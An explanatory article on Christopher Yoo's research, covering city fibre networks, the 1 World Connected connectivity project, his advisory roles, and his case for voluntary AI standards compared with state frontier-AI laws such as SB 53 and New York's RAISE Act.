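The longer record supports Mitchell on Chattanooga and Wilson. According to Mitchell, the first study implied that they would never break even, but they were the only two cities to pass both long-term tests. The record also supports Yoo's general warning, since most of the others were still falling short after a decade or more. The sample probably overstates how well city fibre does, because these networks served larger and denser places than most. All 15 competed with at least one existing broadband provider, so the results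 are a poor guide to towns that had none.

Three cities had published forecasts, so Yoo and his colleagues could look for the causes of failure. Monticello expected 2,543 customers by 2015 but had 1,487, each of whom brought in about half the expected revenue, and it defaulted on its debt. Windom, also in Minnesota, came within 10% of its customer forecast and generated about twice the operating cash it had predicted, although it spent more than planned on running and equipping the network. Yoo and his colleagues conclude that revenue matters more than construction costs or efficient operation. Three cities are too few to establish that, but Mitchell had reached a similar view from experience and named advertising and local involvement as two of the most important factors.

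### 1 World Connected

Another CTIC project, 1 World Connected, deals with people who have no Internet access or make little use of it, whereas the fibre study covered towns that already had broadband. In slides from February, Yoo (2017) described a three-year effort to catalogue the many schemes for connecting these people and find out which methods work in which conditions. He said nobody was testing the schemes systematically.

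The project divides these schemes into supply-side and demand-side. Supply-side schemes provide a connection, for example through a wireless hotspot for refugees. Demand-side schemes give people the skills or the means to use one, as Intel's She Will Connect did by teaching digital skills to women in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. 1 World Connected's *Policy Options for Connecting and Enabling the Next Billion*, a submission to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting, argues that governments need evidence on both. People benefit little from a network they cannot use or from training where there is no signal.

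*The Challenges and Success Factors of Internet Connectivity Initiatives Around the World*, a student researcher's account from the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the team analysed 120 case studies, each with some measure of its effect. By the 2019 forum the team had also begun to compare what the schemes cost, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *DC on Innovative Approaches to Connecting the Unconnected* (2019).

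A government can learn from such cases what others have tried and what it cost. They are weaker evidence of what works, because a scheme that measures its results is probably better run than one that does not, and some of the people it reached might have gone online anyway. The fibre study had an advantage here because its sample included the networks that failed.

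## Present roles and proposals for AI standards

Since 2024, Yoo has published several articles on AI governance. He argues that voluntary standards can achieve much of what others expect from new laws. He also advises outside organizations on AI and other new technologies.

### Current outside roles

Yoo is an adviser to an American Law Institute project on who should be responsible when an AI system causes harm. The institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors that drafts summaries of the law for courts to use, approved the project in October 2024. According to the institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project will build on existing tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. The other advisers include judges, law professors and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

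The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. In September 2025 it announced an academic advisory body that will write policy briefs on emerging technologies. ITU (2025) named Yoo as one of the 26 founding members, who serve an initial term of two years. Silicon Flatirons calls him co-chair of the body, a title that does not appear in ITU's announcement.

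The same undated Silicon Flatirons profile also lists Yoo as general chair of the ACM Conference on Computer Science and Law, which brings together research from the two fields. The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) is a professional society for computer scientists. *SoK* (Feigenbaum and Weitzner, 2025) describes the combined field as "still nascent".

The International Center for Law & Economics' profile *Christopher S. Yoo* also lists him as an academic affiliate of the centre, which is based in Portland, Oregon, and applies economics to regulation and antitrust. The profile is undated and still gives his old Chestnut title, so it may be out of date. The University of Hong Kong lists him at its law and technology centre from July 2025 to June 2028.

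### Private standards compared with government rules

A standard is an agreed way of doing something. Technical standards cover products, such as the shape of a USB-C plug, and management standards cover how an organisation works, for example how it handles security risks. Most standards come from standards bodies, where companies, engineers and sometimes public interest groups negotiate the text. Companies then choose whether to adopt it.

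Yoo and Alexander Mueller, a research fellow at CTIC, want this system to play the leading part in governing AI. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), published in volume 40 of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, distinguishes standards from the ethical principles that many governments and companies have issued. For example, a principle might call for hiring software to be fair, while a standard would specify how to test the software and what to record.

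Mueller and Yoo compare standards with government regulation as it exists, without claiming that standards are ideal. An ideal system would be democratic, expert, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, but these qualities conflict. Public consultation takes time, and the people who know most about a technology often have a financial interest in it. The economist Harold Demsetz used the term "nirvana" fallacy for rejecting a real institution because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. Mueller and Yoo's second-best comparison covers architecture, participation, agility and scale.

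Architecture here means who makes the decisions. If a regulator prescribes a bad technical design, every company has to use it until the rule changes, whereas users can abandon the weaker of two competing private standards. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Yoo's earlier case for network diversity also relied on such experiments. A regulator could instead set a target and let companies decide how to reach it, as with limits on factory emissions. Mueller and Yoo reply that the risks of AI are often too varied to measure that way.

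The obvious weakness is that nobody has to adopt a voluntary standard. Mueller and Yoo concede that a standard for reducing bias may cost a company money without bringing any quick return. Companies may also take their work to whichever standards body will write the weakest text, which would start a race to the bottom. They expect three pressures to limit this behaviour:

- Governments can threaten to regulate if voluntary efforts fail.
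- Existing laws on discrimination, negligence and defective products already apply to AI, and a company that follows a recognised standard can use this as evidence of reasonable care.
- A company that rejects a strict standard with broad public support in favour of a weaker one risks a public backlash.

The second pressure is the most dependable because it requires neither new legislation nor public attention. But it works only if an injured person can discover and prove what went wrong, which is often difficult with AI.

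The main advantage of standards bodies in terms of participation is expertise. Mueller and Yoo report private salaries of up to $800,000 for people with new doctorates in AI, which public agencies can hardly match. This expertise also creates a risk of industry capture, because large companies employ full-time standards specialists and most charities cannot. Standards bodies usually decide by consensus, which does not require unanimity. In one of the article's examples, public interest groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them oppose a proposal. The other 85% could still declare a consensus after a genuine effort to resolve the objections.

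Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants, so that companies could not outvote everyone else. They also recommend rules on conflicts of interest and public money to help under-represented groups take part. They add that large companies also dominate lobbying and public consultations on government rules, and that AI companies have different interests. A chip maker and a firm that builds applications on someone else's model may disagree about who should pay for safety.

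These remedies are sensible, but they make part of the case for standards depend on reforms that have not happened. Mueller and Yoo admit that several of the bodies now writing AI standards "leave much to be desired". The largest international effort, run jointly by the standards organisations ISO and IEC, accepts participants only through national bodies. Its main standard for managing AI costs 199 Swiss francs to read. A strict second-best comparison would set these bodies, with their present faults, against existing regulators.

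Of the advantages the article claims for standards, agility is the best supported. European officials spent more than a year drafting the EU AI Act, assuming that each system would have a particular use. Then ChatGPT became popular, and they had to rewrite the draft to cover general-purpose models. Mueller and Yoo also criticise laws that identify powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU set its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, used 10<sup>26</sup>. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched leading Western systems with much less training.

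Standards can also come too early. In the 1980s ISO designed a complete set of network standards, called OSI, before engineers had tested them in practice. Many governments supported it, but it proved too complicated and lost to the simpler protocols that now run the Internet. But if standards bodies wait for proven methods, people may suffer avoidable harm in the meantime.

Standards bodies are not always faster than legislators. The EU asked two European bodies to write the detailed specifications for its AI Act, and they missed the original deadline of April 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

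A law normally applies only within a country's borders, but a company can follow the same standard everywhere and avoid building a separate product for each country. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that AI needs this uniformity less than the Internet does, because an AI system in one country can work without matching those in another. They also expect governments to interfere in standard-setting. At one telecommunications standards body, Chinese companies reportedly expected their representatives to prove that they had voted for a candidate from Huawei. Mueller and Yoo propose giving governments an open advisory role so that governments have less reason to work through companies.

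### Standards for the AI stack

In a second article, *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo (2026) turns from who should write standards to what they should contain. He starts with the AI stack, the chain of companies that now build AI products. One may supply data, another train a general model, a third adapt it to a particular task and a fourth sell the result.

A standard can specify which company checks an AI system for a particular problem and what each company must tell the next. Suppose a company adapts a model it did not train into a tool for finding tumours in scans, then sells the tool to a children's hospital. The company may not know that all the scans used to train the model came from adults, so the tool may fail even though no one was careless at their own stage. Yoo argues that without standards of this kind, a single company would have to provide the whole system.

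He had already described much of the necessary information in "Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI" (2024). Under many transparency proposals, developers would reveal which variables an algorithm uses and how heavily it weights them. Yoo argued that users also need to know about the training data and the tests before release, and that someone must keep evaluating the system afterwards because some behaviour appears only in real use. The 2026 article develops these ideas into five components of a standard.

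**Performance requirements** state what the system must do. Yoo expects them to differ between industries, and even within one industry a standard may cover only part of the problem. His example is a 2022 standard for automated driving from IEEE, an engineering association. The standard concerns the assumptions in a car's safety software about other road users, such as how hard the vehicle in front might brake. It covers seven common driving situations and does not define safe driving in general. It lists 23 attributes that an inspector can check in advance and six that only real-world use can demonstrate.

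**Data disclosure** covers where the training data came from, how recent and accurate it is, and what range of cases it includes. Models are less reliable outside that range, as in the hospital example. Buyers also need to know which features of the data are closely related. A lender may remove race from its data, but a model can still use postcodes as a substitute if people of different races live in different areas.

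Yoo also wants developers to disclose how much of the data is synthetic, or computer-generated. Synthetic data can add many ordinary examples but may leave out rare events, and he warns that too much of it makes models worse. However, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models avoided collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data instead of replacing it.

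Even good data can go out of date. The property company Zillow closed its programme for buying houses with the help of an algorithm after the pandemic changed the housing market in ways the company had not anticipated. A standard should therefore give buyers enough information to judge when data is too old to rely on.

**Validation methods** are the ways the developer tested the system. The IEEE standard lists seven, from mathematical proofs and simulation to trials on closed courses and public roads. No set of tests can include every situation. A car tested only in simulation may do very well there and still be unready for a wet road, so a buyer needs to know which methods the developer used.

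**Protection against attacks** covers deliberate corruption of the training data and prompts written to make the system misbehave. Buyers need to know what defences exist, but a full description would also help attackers. Yoo acknowledges this conflict but does not resolve it.

**Acceptable risk** is the last component. A model that is 99.999% accurate makes one error per 100,000 uses on average, or ten per million. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63% over 100,000 uses and more than 99.99% over a million. Errors also add up across the stack. If five companies each supply a part with this accuracy, and an error in any part spoils the result, the system makes about 50 errors per million uses.

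Yoo concludes that a standard must specify how much risk the supplier considers acceptable, since no amount of spending will remove all of it. Following Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, he compares an AI system with what would happen without it. A self-driving car should be judged against a competent human driver, since people would still die on the roads without self-driving cars. By this reasoning, 10 errors in a million could be acceptable if people doing the same work would make 30 and the errors were about equally serious.

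Yoo also expects that standards for making the stack work will reduce bias and improve safety, because no company wants to sell a poor product and the final seller usually bears the most liability. This argument is more convincing for safety than for bias. A hospital will notice a scanner that misses tumours, but an employer may be satisfied with hiring software that unfairly rejects some applicants, because those applicants aren't the ones paying for it. In the earlier article, Mueller and Yoo conceded that companies may gain little from standards against bias.

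### State laws and catastrophic risk

In the 2026 article, Yoo argues that governments have shifted policy from preventing harm towards promoting productivity, while still managing risk. His evidence includes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the EU's proposal to postpone parts of the AI Act and Australia's decision in December 2025 not to proceed with mandatory AI guardrails.

American states added obligations during the same period. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first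 state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

These laws apply to only a few very large companies, and they do not refute Yoo's account, which is about national governments and the EU. Still, the trend is narrower than a general retreat from regulation, because legislators added rules for the most powerful models while becoming more cautious about broad rules for AI.

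In the earlier article, Mueller and Yoo rely on the threat of regulation to make companies take voluntary standards seriously. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois help keep that threat credible.

Binding laws and voluntary standards can also work together. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate national standards, international standards, and the industry's agreed best practices. Auditors in Illinois will also need standards to measure companies against. This supports Yoo's point that nobody can assess a system without a standard, although in these cases the law creates the demand for standards.

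All three state laws address catastrophic harm, which receives little attention in either article. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Yoo mentions that it requires developers to share summaries of their assessments of such risks, and he expects future efforts to add substance to such disclosure rules. Mueller and Yoo discuss SB 1047, which targeted the most serious risks, mainly to criticise its computation threshold. They also consider the argument that waiting for proven safety measures could expose the public to avoidable danger, but answer that untested standards may go unused or give only an illusion of safety. Yoo does not estimate in either article how likely a catastrophe is or say whether voluntary standards would be enough to prevent one.

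Yoo's framework fits frequent, limited errors better than rare, very costly ones. An error that happens once in 100,000 uses and costs $100 adds a tenth of a cent to the expected cost of each use. One that happens once in a billion uses and costs $10 billion adds $10, yet it hardly changes the accuracy figure and may never appear in a test. Evaluation after release will find the first kind of error quickly, but it may find the second only after the damage is done.

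Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, favours binding rules for such cases. Mueller and Yoo cite his 1999 book on how the design of technology can regulate behaviour, an idea central to their case for standards. In August 2024 Lessig and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed a public letter supporting SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to write and follow safety plans. They considered it the minimum for effective regulation. A voluntary standard could call for the same plans, but a company under pressure to release its next model could drop them.
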